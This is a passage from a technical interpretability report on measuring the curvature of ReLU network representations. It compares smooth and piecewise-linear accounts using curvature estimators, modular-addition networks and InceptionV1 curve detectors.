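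Two directions a small distance Δ apart differ by about 2√(Δ/π) radians. Setting Δ = 2π/n, the width of one sector, gives √(8/n), the approximate turn at a single kink in the finite ring. The square-root relation also adds a third possible outcome to the test of scale, between those for a smooth curve and an isolated kink. In a very wide ReLU code, halving the spacing divides the turning angle by only √2, until the spacing is small enough to separate individual kinks.

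Poole and colleagues derive a formula for how curvature changes from layer to layer in wide random networks:

κ̄²(new) = 3χ₂/χ₁² + κ̄²(old)/χ₁.

Here κ̄ is the curvature adjusted for the layer's width, χ₁ measures how much a layer stretches small distances, and χ₂ is proportional to the average squared second derivative of the activation function. For a ReLU, the second derivative is an infinitely narrow spike whose square has infinite area, so χ₂ is infinite. Their finding that curvature settles to a fixed value with depth therefore doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, although they say in their abstract that the analysis applies to arbitrary nonlinearities. Their simulations use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

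### Kinks as weights

When a network has one input t and one output, we can find the exact size of every kink from its weights. For a single hidden layer,

f(t) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢt + bᵢ),

unit i switches at tᵢ = −bᵢ/wᵢ, and the slope of f increases there by aᵢ|wᵢ|. Mathematicians write this as a distributional second derivative,

f″(t) = Σ aᵢ|wᵢ| δ(t − tᵢ),

where δ is a spike of area 1. The total bend, ∫|f″|, is then the sum of |aᵢ||wᵢ| if no two kinks coincide. If they do, the kinks can partly cancel. This estimator needs no step size and no sampled data. It measures changes in slope instead of angles, so it depends on the units of t and f. In a deeper network, we also have to work out where each later unit switches along the path.

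The total bend has a close connection with the size of the weights, which training often penalises. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, define the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the biases. They prove that the lowest cost at which a single hidden layer of unlimited width can represent f is

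max(∫|f″(t)| dt, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|).

The first term arises because multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive constant and dividing aᵢ by it leaves the function unchanged. Among these rescalings, the unit's penalty is smallest when |aᵢ| and |wᵢ| are equal, where it is |aᵢ||wᵢ|, the size of the unit's kink. The second term matters for functions with large overall slopes, such as a straight line, which has no bend but still needs weights.

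This result bears on the choice between curves and pieces because the penalty depends on the total bend, not on how the network divides it up. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines always achieves the smallest penalty possible for an exact fit, although other functions may achieve it too. They trained networks of 20 and 100 units to fit the same ten points, and both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but with different functions. In places, a gradual change of slope incurred the same penalty as an abrupt one. In this setting, a penalty on the weights gives no reason to expect a smooth-looking curve over a few sharp corners, or vice versa.

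*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the theorem to several inputs. It replaces the second derivative with a more complicated measure based on the Radon transform, which integrates a function over hyperplanes. Hyperplanes are a natural choice because each first-layer unit has its kink along one. For finite networks, *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (2020) notes that the jumps in slope come only from the nonlinearity, and that bounding the weights and the input range also bounds the slope.

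### Fitting a smooth shape

Other estimators replace the path with a differentiable one. Their curvature estimates are finite at kinks but depend on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

Finite differences estimate the second derivative of f from three nearby values:

[f(t + h) − 2f(t) + f(t − h)] / h².

Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, estimate curvature using finite differences on dense grids of images that vary in, for example, position, size and rotation. They show that the error in scalar curvature shrinks in proportion to the square of the grid spacing if the surface has five continuous derivatives. On spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid, their method was more accurate than an earlier estimator for scattered points, even when they gave that estimator the best neighbourhood radius at every point.

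A surface made by ReLUs doesn't meet the smoothness condition. At a kink where the slope jumps by J, the formula above gives J/h, which doubles when we halve h. Koulakis and Seibold also warn that very fine grids introduce pixel artifacts if the image resolution stays fixed. A failure to converge therefore doesn't always come from the network.

**Local quadratic fits.** This approach fits a tangent plane to the points around a sample and then a quadratic function to their distances from that plane. In each perpendicular direction, the fit is

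f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the slope and the eigenvalues of H are the principal curvatures. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, average the absolute values of these curvatures. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.00016 for the input images to 3.0 at the output. Most of the rise came at the beginning and end of the network, with a long plateau between. In untrained networks, the later layers were flat.

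The method needs many close neighbours, which ordinary datasets don't provide. Kaufman and Azencot therefore made 1,024 variants of each image by removing different combinations of its ten faintest components. The variants of an image are all sums of the same fixed components, so they lie in a flat slice of image space. Although the paper does not discuss it, this means that any genuine curvature in a later layer of a piecewise-linear network must come from boundaries between regions, because the network is affine within each region and an affine map keeps a flat slice flat.

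The estimated curvature still depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The best quadratic fit to a single kink at the centre of an interval of half-width r has a second derivative of 0.94J/r, so halving the interval's width doubles the estimate. A neighbourhood within one region gives zero. The rise in ResNet18 could therefore reflect stronger kinks, more boundaries within each neighbourhood, or a change in the neighbourhood's size from layer to layer.

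**Softplus.** We can also replace each ReLU in the network with

softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β,

which rounds the corner at zero and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Each spike in the second derivative becomes a bump with the same area and a height of β/4. This allows standard software to calculate curvature without missing the kinks. However, the analyst has to choose β. For the sum of the eight-unit ring's outputs, the second derivative at a sector boundary is 2.6 when β is 10 and 47.6 when β is 100. In very wide layers, χ₂ grows in proportion to β, so there is no stable value to approach. A low β is no solution either, because it changes the function that the network computes.

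**A smooth decoder.** Acosta and colleagues leave the network unchanged and train a second one to reproduce the shape of its activations. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each data point to a few variables and rebuilds it with a decoder. For ring-shaped data, they force the compressed variable to lie on a circle. The decoder uses tanh or softplus, so they can differentiate it twice. For a curve, their measure of curvature is the component of acceleration perpendicular to the path, divided by the squared speed, up to a constant factor.

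Acosta and colleagues report errors between 0.5% and 5% on artificially deformed circles with noise of up to 12% of the radius. These errors are squared differences relative to squared curvatures, so a 5% error means a typical difference of roughly 30%. The method also requires the analyst to first establish that the data form a ring, which Acosta and colleagues do with persistent homology, a technique for detecting holes in a cloud of points.

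The test shapes were all smooth, and so is the decoder. If we applied it to the ring's code, it would round off the kinks by an amount that depended on the decoder's size and training. A smooth curvature profile from this method therefore isn't evidence that the network's representation is smooth. The opposite error is also possible, since *Γ-VAE* (2024) observes that ordinary VAEs often produce sharp variations in the fitted surface. It adds a curvature penalty during training, which makes the surface easier to interpret, but the measured curvature then partly reflects the strength of the penalty. *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) fits a different kind of smooth model to recordings of brain activity and reports scalar and sectional curvature, both of which are intrinsic and would be zero for a ring.

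### The metric induced by the network

A network can stretch a path without bending it. The induced metric, also called the pullback metric, records this stretching. If the activations z depend on variables p₁, p₂ and so on, its entries are

G_ij = (∂z/∂pᵢ) · (∂z/∂pⱼ).

With one variable, G is the squared speed of the code. It is large where the network separates nearby inputs and small where it maps them to almost the same point. It needs only first derivatives, so we can calculate it exactly inside each linear region of a ReLU network. It can jump at a boundary between regions, but in the ring it is n/4 on both sides of every kink. The ring's metric is therefore uniform, and the kinks can't be detected from it.

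*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) uses the metric to study how small networks turn continuous inputs into yes-or-no answers. The inputs are pairs of angles, each given as a point on a circle, so they form a torus. In the main task, the network must decide whether exactly one of the angles lies between 0° and 180°. After training, the hidden layer stretched the torus where either angle is near 0° or 180°, the edges of that range, and compressed it elsewhere. The output layer's metric instead followed the boundaries between yes and no answers.

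They also calculated the intrinsic curvature of the torus in the hidden layer, which instead peaked near 90° and 270°, the centres of the classes. The network had learned to discard the cosine of each angle. This collapses each circle to a line segment with the class centres at its ends, where the circle folds back on itself. Curvature is highest at these folds, but changing the angle there has almost no effect on the activations, so an analyst who took high curvature as a sign of an important decision would look in the wrong places.

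This geometry depended on the size of the initial weights. Networks with small initial weights developed regular peaks and gave correct answers on a part of the torus left out of training. Those with large initial weights stayed mostly flat, with small peaks scattered at random, and failed on the missing part. Adding noise to the training angles lowered the curvature at the class centres, eventually below zero.

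These networks use tanh, so Brandon and colleagues could differentiate them as many times as they needed. The same curvature calculation on a ReLU network would show only how each region's affine map distorts the torus, and would miss any contribution from the boundaries between regions.

### Measuring a real layer

A curvature value means little unless we know which space it was measured in. For example, a 128-unit ring turns through 360° in its planar readout but 2,198° in its full code, including the arcs. The relevant space for explaining what a later layer does is that layer's readout. If W is the readout matrix, the velocity jump at each boundary in that space is W(A_s − A_r)x′, which may be much smaller than the jump in the code, or even zero.

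Plots can be misleading for the same reason. Poole and colleagues passed a circle through deep random tanh networks with large weights. In two- and three-dimensional plots, the bends seemed to tighten from layer to layer. But their radius, calculated in the full space, stayed constant while the path grew longer and made more turns.

The spacing of the samples matters just as much. The next table gives the total turning angle when we sample the ring's code at evenly spaced points, starting from a sector boundary. The last row is the limit as the spacing goes to zero.

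| Points sampled | 8 units | 32 units | 128 units | Planar readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 590° | 539° | 535° | 360° |
| 32 | 758° | 993° | 858° | 360° |
| 128 | 818° | 1,201° | 1,873° | 360° |
| Limit | 840° | 1,287° | 2,198° | 360° |

With eight points, the widest ring appears to turn the least, although it turns the most. Measuring at any single spacing would rank the rings wrongly or understate their differences. We should therefore vary the spacing over a wide range and report the whole pattern, including the smallest spacing that affects the readout.

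An estimate of curvature should also separate bends in the data from bends that the ReLUs create. One way is to replace the curved path of inputs with a straight line between two of its points, so that every bend in the activations comes from a region boundary. Another is to keep the curved path and add up the two contributions separately, using A_r x″ inside the regions for the data and the velocity jumps between regions for the ReLUs. In the eight-unit ring, this gives 360° from the data and 480° from the ReLUs. For a layer deep in a network, "the data" means the activations that enter the layer, which earlier ReLUs may already have bent.

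Even bends that clearly come from the ReLUs may not result from learning. Suppose 128 units have no biases and weight vectors of length one that point in random directions in the plane. Each unit switches twice as x goes round the circle, and the 256 kinks turn the code by about 2,600° in total. The regular ring of the same size turns by only 1,838° at its kinks, because its units switch in pairs. We should therefore expect a lot of turning from an untrained layer, and the useful quantity is how much training changes it.

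A trained network needs to be compared with an untrained one that has the same architecture and initial weights, using the same estimator. Kaufman and Azencot found that untrained image classifiers became flat in later layers. In Poole and colleagues' random networks, total turning grew exponentially with depth when the weights were large, whereas smaller weights made nearby points converge. The two studies used different estimators, and their initial networks may also have been in different regimes.

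Finally, noise can look like curvature. Noise here means variation caused by the rest of the input, such as the words around a given character count, since a network usually produces the same activations for the same input. Suppose the true path is a straight line in a high-dimensional space, and each sampled point has independent random error. If the typical error is a tenth as long as the step between points, the measured path turns by about 14° at every step. If the error is as long as the step, the turn is about 90°. When the error is much longer than the step, the angle approaches 120°, because successive steps share a point and its error shifts them in opposite directions. Halving the spacing increases the angle, which doesn't happen on a smooth curve or at a single kink.

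Averaging many examples reduces this noise, but it also spreads out the kinks. If we average the code over a window of angles, its direction at each point becomes that of the straight line joining the two ends of the window. For the infinitely wide ring, whose true turning is infinite, a 45° window gives a total of 607° and an 11.25° window gives 1,002°. Broad shapes, such as the ripples in Haiku's counting curve, can remain after averaging over a few neighbouring values, but the apparent sharpness of the finest bends depends largely on the window. We should therefore measure the same layer with several windows, and on individual examples where the noise is low enough.

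## Modular addition: a sum over neurons or an integral

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number. Modulo 59, for example, 40 + 30 is 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. Small networks learn the task well, and for one trained ReLU layer we have both a smooth formula and measurements of the individual neurons. We can apply one of the four tests, comparing the lengths of the two descriptions at equal accuracy, to a network that nobody designed by hand.

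### Clock and pizza

Networks trained on modular addition usually place the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency 12, the number a is at the angle ka, where k = 2π × 12/59, so counting from 0 to 59 goes round the circle twelve times. A typical network uses three to five frequencies.

The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, adds the two angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of

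cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some architectures prefer a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

It lies at half the angle we want, or directly opposite. The ReLU layer doubles the angle, which also removes the ambiguity, and the logits become

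|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)).

The first factor is a weakness because it can shrink the logits to almost nothing. On the circle of frequency 12, the numbers 30 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the logits fall to 2.7% of their full size. The answer then depends on the other frequencies.

Later work disputes that these are two separate algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network released with the 2023 paper. In both, the inputs to the ReLU units with a given frequency formed the same filled disc, and two principal components captured more than 99% of the variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both networks as approximate versions of the Chinese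 Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several pieces of partial information. The two logit formulas are still useful because they predict different network outputs.

### From neurons to an integral

*The Clock and the Pizza* ran the ReLU layer on every possible input and showed that it doubles the angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to explain how. Their main network is a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units, and its attention averages the two numbers. The network answers all 3,481 pairs correctly.

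The network uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and nearly every neuron specialises in one of them. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and more than 98% of the variance in its output weights. Each neuron also has an input phase φ, which determines the direction it responds to most strongly, just as each unit in the ring had its own vector. Its output weights form a wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ.

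Apart from the pizza factor, the neurons of one frequency therefore contribute

Σ wᵢ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit for c, where wᵢ is the strength of neuron i. If the phases covered the circle densely and evenly, the sum would approach an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over φ from −π to π. On this account, each neuron is a rectangle under a curve. Its strength gives the width, and the value of the function at its phase gives the height.

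The integral also explains where the doubling comes from. ReLU(cos φ) is the sum of a constant and waves that complete one, two, four, six and so on cycles as φ goes round the circle. Multiplying by cos(kc + 2φ) and integrating removes everything except the two-cycle wave. A linear unit would produce only the one-cycle wave, making the integral zero, so the smooth result depends on the ReLU's corner.

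The infinite-width lens, a method from Yip and colleagues, treats a finite layer as an approximation to an infinitely wide one. It requires that the neurons can be ordered along a line or circle so that neighbours respond almost identically to every input, and that the strengths roughly match the spacing between neurons. In this layer, the neurons are ordered by phase.

### What it costs to prove the formula

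Yip and colleagues use compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), to measure how much the integral explains. The researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed upper bound on some error. A good explanation gives a tight bound with little computation.

Without any explanation, the only option is to run every input. Each of the 512 units reads 128 numbers, so this takes about 228 million multiplications. Yip and colleagues aimed for an amount of computation proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about 69,000 here. Checking the integral takes far less, because the computation grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, 512 + 59.

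That step relies on the function under the integral never having a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the top of its rectangle can miss the curve by at most 2x. Adding up these worst cases bounds the total error for every a, b and c. The proof also allows for output phases that differ slightly from 2φ.

The table compares this limit with the error that Yip and colleagues found by trying every input. Both are divided by the typical size of the integral, so an explanation that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

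| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The formula is accurate to within 5%, but the proven bounds on its error are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. Part of the gap comes from the neurons' positions. The rectangles differ in width and most are not centred on their phases, so the proof has to allow for how far each one extends from its phase.

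The rest comes from the proof technique, which assumes that every rectangle's error is in the worst direction, although the errors largely cancel. The average gap between phases at frequency 12 implies about 116 neurons. By direct calculation, 116 evenly spaced phases would give an error below 0.001, but the slope argument would still give an upper bound of 0.20. *Compact Proofs* identifies the same problem in a different task, where small errors with no usable pattern add up in the guarantee.

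The trained phases are far from evenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is close to what random placement would give. But 116 random phases with equal strengths would typically produce an error of about 0.3, six times the actual one, so the trained phases and strengths must balance each other much better than chance. The proof would be tighter if it used this balance, but Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to compute its effect efficiently.

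The smooth formula needs a frequency and a scale for each of the four circles, or eight numbers. The sum over neurons needs a phase and a strength for each of the 512 neurons, or 1,024 numbers. The formula is much shorter, and it is sufficient if a 5% error in the integral is acceptable. Removing that error requires knowing where the neurons are, so which account is better depends on the accuracy needed, as the third position predicted.

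A table of linear regions would be even longer. If we ignore biases and minor frequencies, the 116 units at frequency 12 divide their plane into as many as 232 sectors. The midpoints of all possible inputs lie in only 118 directions, so many sectors would contain one direction or none, and the table would explain little more than a list of answers would.

### The other 150 networks

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. The rest of the analysis uses only the first 100 networks. In 78 of these, the doubled input phase predicted the output phase with an R² above 0.9 at every frequency.

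The evidence for even coverage is weaker. Only 54 of the 100 networks met the criterion that the standard deviation of the gaps between phases be less than their mean. This test is lenient, since randomly placed phases come close to passing it.

The integral was more accurate than these irregular gaps suggest. Yip and colleagues checked 358 combinations of network and frequency, and in 82% of them every actual error was below 0.1, compared with a typical integral of 0.85. For those combinations, the median proven limit on the error was 0.40, 47% of the integral's size. Most networks therefore seem to use the method, but the figures for the proven limits leave out the third of networks that fitted the description less well.

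The proofs also cover only each neuron's main frequency and one half of the ReLU, and they omit the biases and the signals that bypass the layer. Their guarantees concern the integral approximation and don't establish that the network gives the right answer.

### How the error shrinks with even phases

The eight-unit ring from the background section can also double an angle if we add a third readout, which gives the unit at angle θᵢ an output weight of cos(kc − 2θᵢ). We calculated this example directly for this report.

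A sum over finitely many evenly spaced phases no longer removes every unwanted wave. If the number of phases n is even and above 4, the largest unwanted waves left have n − 2 and n + 2 cycles. A wave with m cycles is 3/(m² − 1) times the size of the two-cycle wave that carries the answer.

| Phases | Error from wave n − 2 | Error from wave n + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 0.33% | 0.26% |
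| 116 | 0.023% | 0.022% |

Suppose a network adds modulo 59 with a single circle of frequency 1 and eight evenly spaced phases. The two errors partly offset each other, but together with the smaller ones they shift the doubled angle by up to 3.16°. Neighbouring answers are 6.10° apart, so any shift above 3.05° produces the wrong answer. The network gets 10 of the 59 possible sums wrong, each by one. With 32 phases, the shift never exceeds about 0.04° and every answer is correct.

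An odd number of phases gives smaller errors than expected from this pattern. When n is even, each phase has an opposite that adds the same information about the doubled angle. With nine phases there are no such pairs, and the largest errors are 1.2% and 0.75%.

When the phases are evenly spaced, adding one number, n, to the smooth account is therefore enough to predict its error, but in the trained network the error depends on all the phases and strengths.

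### The term the first formula missed

The integral leads to the pizza formula, but the network's logits didn't fit that formula best. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits, then repeated the comparison using only part of the ReLU. Any ReLU splits into a linear half and an absolute-value half:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The table shows the R² of each fit.

| Logits | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
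|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| From the absolute-value half only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The absolute-value half does what the integral predicts, so something in the linear half must turn pizza logits into near-clock logits. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak second frequency in each neuron's input, usually twice the main one. Its phase is also regular, at about 2φ + π. Integrating this component gives a contribution proportional to

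−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)).

For the numbers 30 and 3 on the circle of frequency 12, cos(k(a − b)) is almost exactly −1. The new term then adds to the correct answer's logit at nearly full strength, where the pizza factor is close to zero. When a and b are equal, the term slightly reduces logits that are already large. Overall, this makes the logits depend less on the difference between a and b, in line with the clock formula.

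The derivation treats the second frequency as if it had its own ReLU, although it shares one with the main frequency. This matters less because the integral of the new term comes entirely from the linear half of the ReLU, where contributions add. However, the formula ignores how the two frequencies can interact in the absolute-value half.

The first smooth account was therefore incomplete, and adding another smooth term corrected it. The correction leaves little room for adjustment because it specifies both the frequency and the phase of the missing component. Across the other networks, about 84% of neurons also had a second-strongest frequency that was twice the main one. A list of linear regions would have reproduced the correct logits from the start, but it wouldn't have shown that the discrepancy had a single cause.

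### Replacing the ReLU after training

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a simpler network, which had no attention and used 512 ReLU units to add modulo 23. Each neuron had one frequency, output phases were double the input phases, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost uniformly. The averages of the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all close to zero. Balance of this kind keeps the integral's error low because the waves with few cycles are the largest.

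They then replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x and x³. The functions that worked all have an even part, which has the same value at x and −x.

This is strong evidence for the smooth account. With x² in place of the ReLU, the network has no linear regions and still gets every answer right. The calculation needs a function that produces a two-cycle wave, and the ReLU's corner is only one way to get it. However, the test only measures which answer has the highest logit, which can stay the same while the logits change, and a network with 512 units for 23 numbers can tolerate a lot of error. He and colleagues also show that the idealised x² version gives false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the correct one.

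He et al. argue that the contributions of the linear half cancel when the phases are balanced, which appears to conflict slightly with the results of Yip et al. This cancellation holds if each neuron has a single frequency, but the networks of Yip et al. had the extra component at twice the main frequency.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden units to add modulo 97, giving each unit separate weights for the two numbers. The input weights formed near-perfect square waves rather than cosine waves, with almost every weight close to one of two values and a few in between where the sign changed. The output phase still equaled the sum of the two input phases, as expected.

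In these networks, the smooth circle poorly describes the input to a single neuron, although the sum over many neurons can still produce a smooth wave. He and colleagues, by contrast, found that cosines fitted their ReLU network's weights almost perfectly. The studies differ in the modulus, in whether the two numbers being added share weights, and in how much of the data the networks were trained on, but neither tests which difference explains the conflicting results.

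Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong, and these reached only 0.40% accuracy on new pairs. When he kept each neuron's main frequency and phases but replaced its input weights with ideal square waves and its output weights with cosines, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The regular structure was present in the original weights, but an analyst who relied on it alone would have wrongly predicted that the networks could add.

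### What it costs to use ReLUs

A quadratic unit, which squares its input, needs very few neurons for the same calculation. The square of a cosine contains only a constant and a two-cycle wave, so three evenly spaced phases give cos(k(a + b − c)) exactly, apart from the pizza factor's counterpart. A ReLU produces infinitely many extra waves, and some always remain in the result when the number of evenly spaced phases is finite. This comparison also comes from direct calculation.

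Swaroop measured the loss in accuracy in networks he constructed by hand for addition modulo 97, with random phases and cosine output weights. The table gives their average accuracy over 40 seeds.

| Hidden units | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs | Quadratic, cosine inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.2% | 19.4% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 99.97% |
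| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |

With cosine inputs, ReLU networks need three to four times as many units as quadratic networks to reach about 95% accuracy. Square waves narrow this gap slightly, which may be why training produced them. However, Swaroop proves that all the constructions become perfectly accurate as the width grows, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar result for cosine weights with random phases.

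A sine unit fits modular addition even better, because both are periodic. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) compares two-layer sine and ReLU networks that add m numbers modulo p. Two sine units are enough for any fixed m. One computes the sine of the total angle, the other computes its cosine, and the output weights combine them into cos(k(sum − c)).

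For ReLU networks, they prove that the number of units must be at least

(m − p)/(p + 2).

For two numbers modulo 59, this requirement is negative, so the theorem places no constraint on the task in this section. It constrains the network only when the count of numbers being added is much larger than the modulus. The evidence for two numbers is experimental. Modulo 307, sine networks outperformed ReLU networks of the same width, and their lead grew as the networks became narrower, until training began to fail.

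Huang and Li also trained networks on sums of between 2 and 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough data, the sine networks remained almost perfect, while the ReLU networks did poorly even on the lengths used in training and no better than chance on longer ones. Huang and Li prove that no ReLU network of this type can handle two lengths unless the lengths differ by a multiple of p.

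However, this impossibility comes from the lack of biases, not from the linear pieces. Without biases, multiplying a ReLU network's input by a positive number never changes which answer scores highest. The network must therefore give the same answer for two 1s as for three 1s, since one input is a multiple of the other. A network of |x| or x² units without biases would fail for the same reason.

In another of their experiments, a small transformer that added three numbers modulo 97 needed much less data with sine units than with ReLUs or GELUs. GELUs are smooth too, so most of the sine's advantage in that experiment must come from its repetition rather than its smoothness. Swaroop's comparison with quadratic units is a better measure of the disadvantage of the ReLU's corner, although quadratic units also suit this calculation unusually well.

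A ReLU network can also do modular addition without building a curve. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) constructs one that takes the two numbers as ordinary quantities instead of points on a circle. With one hidden layer of at most 4N + 2 units, it returns the exact sum modulo N, even if each input is off by up to 1/16. For N = 59, that is at most 238 units, fewer than half as many as in the network Yip and colleagues studied. To tolerate such errors, the output must be flat around every whole-number total and change only in between, like a staircase that drops back to zero at 59. The natural way to explain this network is to list those steps.

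## Two trained classifiers: curve orientation and a nested text feature

The smooth account of modular addition is largely a formula that mathematicians already knew, but most networks learn tasks that nobody can describe with such a neat formula. Two ReLU classifiers, one for images and one for short texts, let us compare the smooth and piecewise-linear accounts on tasks of this kind. In the image classifier, a circle explains a group of neurons better than their linear regions do. In the text classifier, a single fold explains nearly as much as the bullseye that plots suggest, and it uses far fewer numbers.

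### Ten neurons for the direction of an arc

Black and colleagues counted region boundaries between classes in InceptionV1. Layer 3b of that network contains ten ReLU neurons that respond to arcs in a small patch of the image. An arc can bulge in any direction, so its orientation ranges over a full 360°. The candidate feature manifold is the circle of these orientations in activation space, not the arcs in the images.

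Researchers published the first detailed study of curve detectors in 2020, when interpretability researchers disagreed about whether single neurons represent anything a person could name. The group considered these neurons a good test because they are only a few layers from the pixels and arcs are easy to draw. The study took months, although the group had expected it to take a week.

"Curve Detectors" reports that images optimised to excite a neuron always contained curves, even when the optimisation also rewarded variety. One researcher also sorted more than 800 images by eye without seeing the activations. For the neuron studied most closely, clear and imperfect curves near its preferred orientation accounted for 55% of its expected activation. This is less than one might hope, although some of the other images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed.

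To study orientation, the group rotated natural images and drew artificial arcs. Each neuron's response formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding, another began to. Some artificial arcs raised a neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average.

In the labelled images, arcs about 45° from a neuron's preferred orientation left the input to its ReLU near zero, and arcs further away made it strongly negative. Each neuron is therefore active across roughly 90° of orientation, so two or three of the ten respond to a typical arc. The range is wider for tight arcs, which contain more directions than shallow ones.

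An idealised version of the family shows what these overlaps imply. (Its figures come from direct calculation, not from a published source.) Suppose the ten preferred orientations are 36° apart and each neuron outputs

ReLU(cos δ − cos 45°),

where δ is the angle between the arc's orientation and the neuron's preferred one. This is the ring from the background section with a bias that narrows each unit's response. As the arc turns through 360°, every neuron switches on once and off once. The code therefore has 20 kinks, 18° apart, and the number of active neurons alternates between two and three.

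The boundaries between these 20 pieces don't correspond to anything we would call a change in meaning. A neuron's output has already fallen to zero when it switches off, and the arcs on either side of the boundary look the same. A later layer could recover the orientation to within 5.1° with the same weighted sum as the ring's first readout. The error repeats every 36° and is largest at the region boundaries. With 20 neurons of the same width, it stays below 0.2°. One number, the orientation, therefore replaces a table of 20 affine maps with little loss of accuracy.

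### Gaps, extra detectors and fragile responses

The real family's preferred orientations are less evenly spaced than the idealised family's. The 2020 study found two large gaps between neighbouring orientations and some smaller gaps on the opposite side. If we remove one neuron from the idealised ten, an arc 9° from the missing orientation activates only one neighbour, and the readout is wrong by 27°. We can predict where such errors will occur from a list of the neurons, but not from the statement that the layer represents orientation on a circle.

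The list was also incomplete. The group had already noticed "double curve" neurons, which respond to arcs in two very different orientations and partly fill the gaps in orientation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features with the same kind of artificial arcs. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps, where no single neuron's response peaked.

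Gorton also examined a double curve neuron. The three dictionary features that contributed most to it were a detector for each of its two orientations and a detector for both. She suspected that the double detector was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double detector's maximum activation fell and the single detectors' maximum activations rose. This supports the view that the neuron carries two separate features, although changing the penalty also affects what an autoencoder learns in other ways.

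These results favour the circle over the list of neurons. Someone who believed that the layer covers all orientations had a reason to look for detectors in the gaps, even though the ten neurons alone suggested that the network would barely detect curves there. The evidence is still limited, because Gorton presents examples and doesn't claim to have shown a general pattern.

Her main autoencoder for layer 3b also covered only the parallel branch with 5×5 filters. When she later trained autoencoders on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely in that branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, and curve detectors were overrepresented among the concentrated features. A complete list of the neurons that represent orientation would therefore have to include neurons outside the 5×5 branch, where researchers first looked.

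Dictionary features are not linear regions, so filling the gaps with more of them isn't evidence for the piecewise account. The neurons and their weights do explain how the network builds the circle. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the curve neurons back to line and edge detectors in earlier layers. They then wrote the weights of an artificial version of the circuit by hand, and its curve neurons responded to artificial arcs approximately as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations.

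This is a demanding test, because a mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce the right tuning. It also covers the weights themselves, which a coordinate on a circle does not describe. The smooth account still helps. If each neuron detects a rotated version of the same arc, one design can work for the whole family, just as one rotation generated all eight maps of the ring.

The circle also leaves out "echoes" in the two layers before 3b, where curve neurons respond weakly to arcs facing the opposite way. These echoes are gone by layer 3b. In layer 4a, one neuron seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses. It turned out to respond to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so orientation is probably the wrong coordinate for it.

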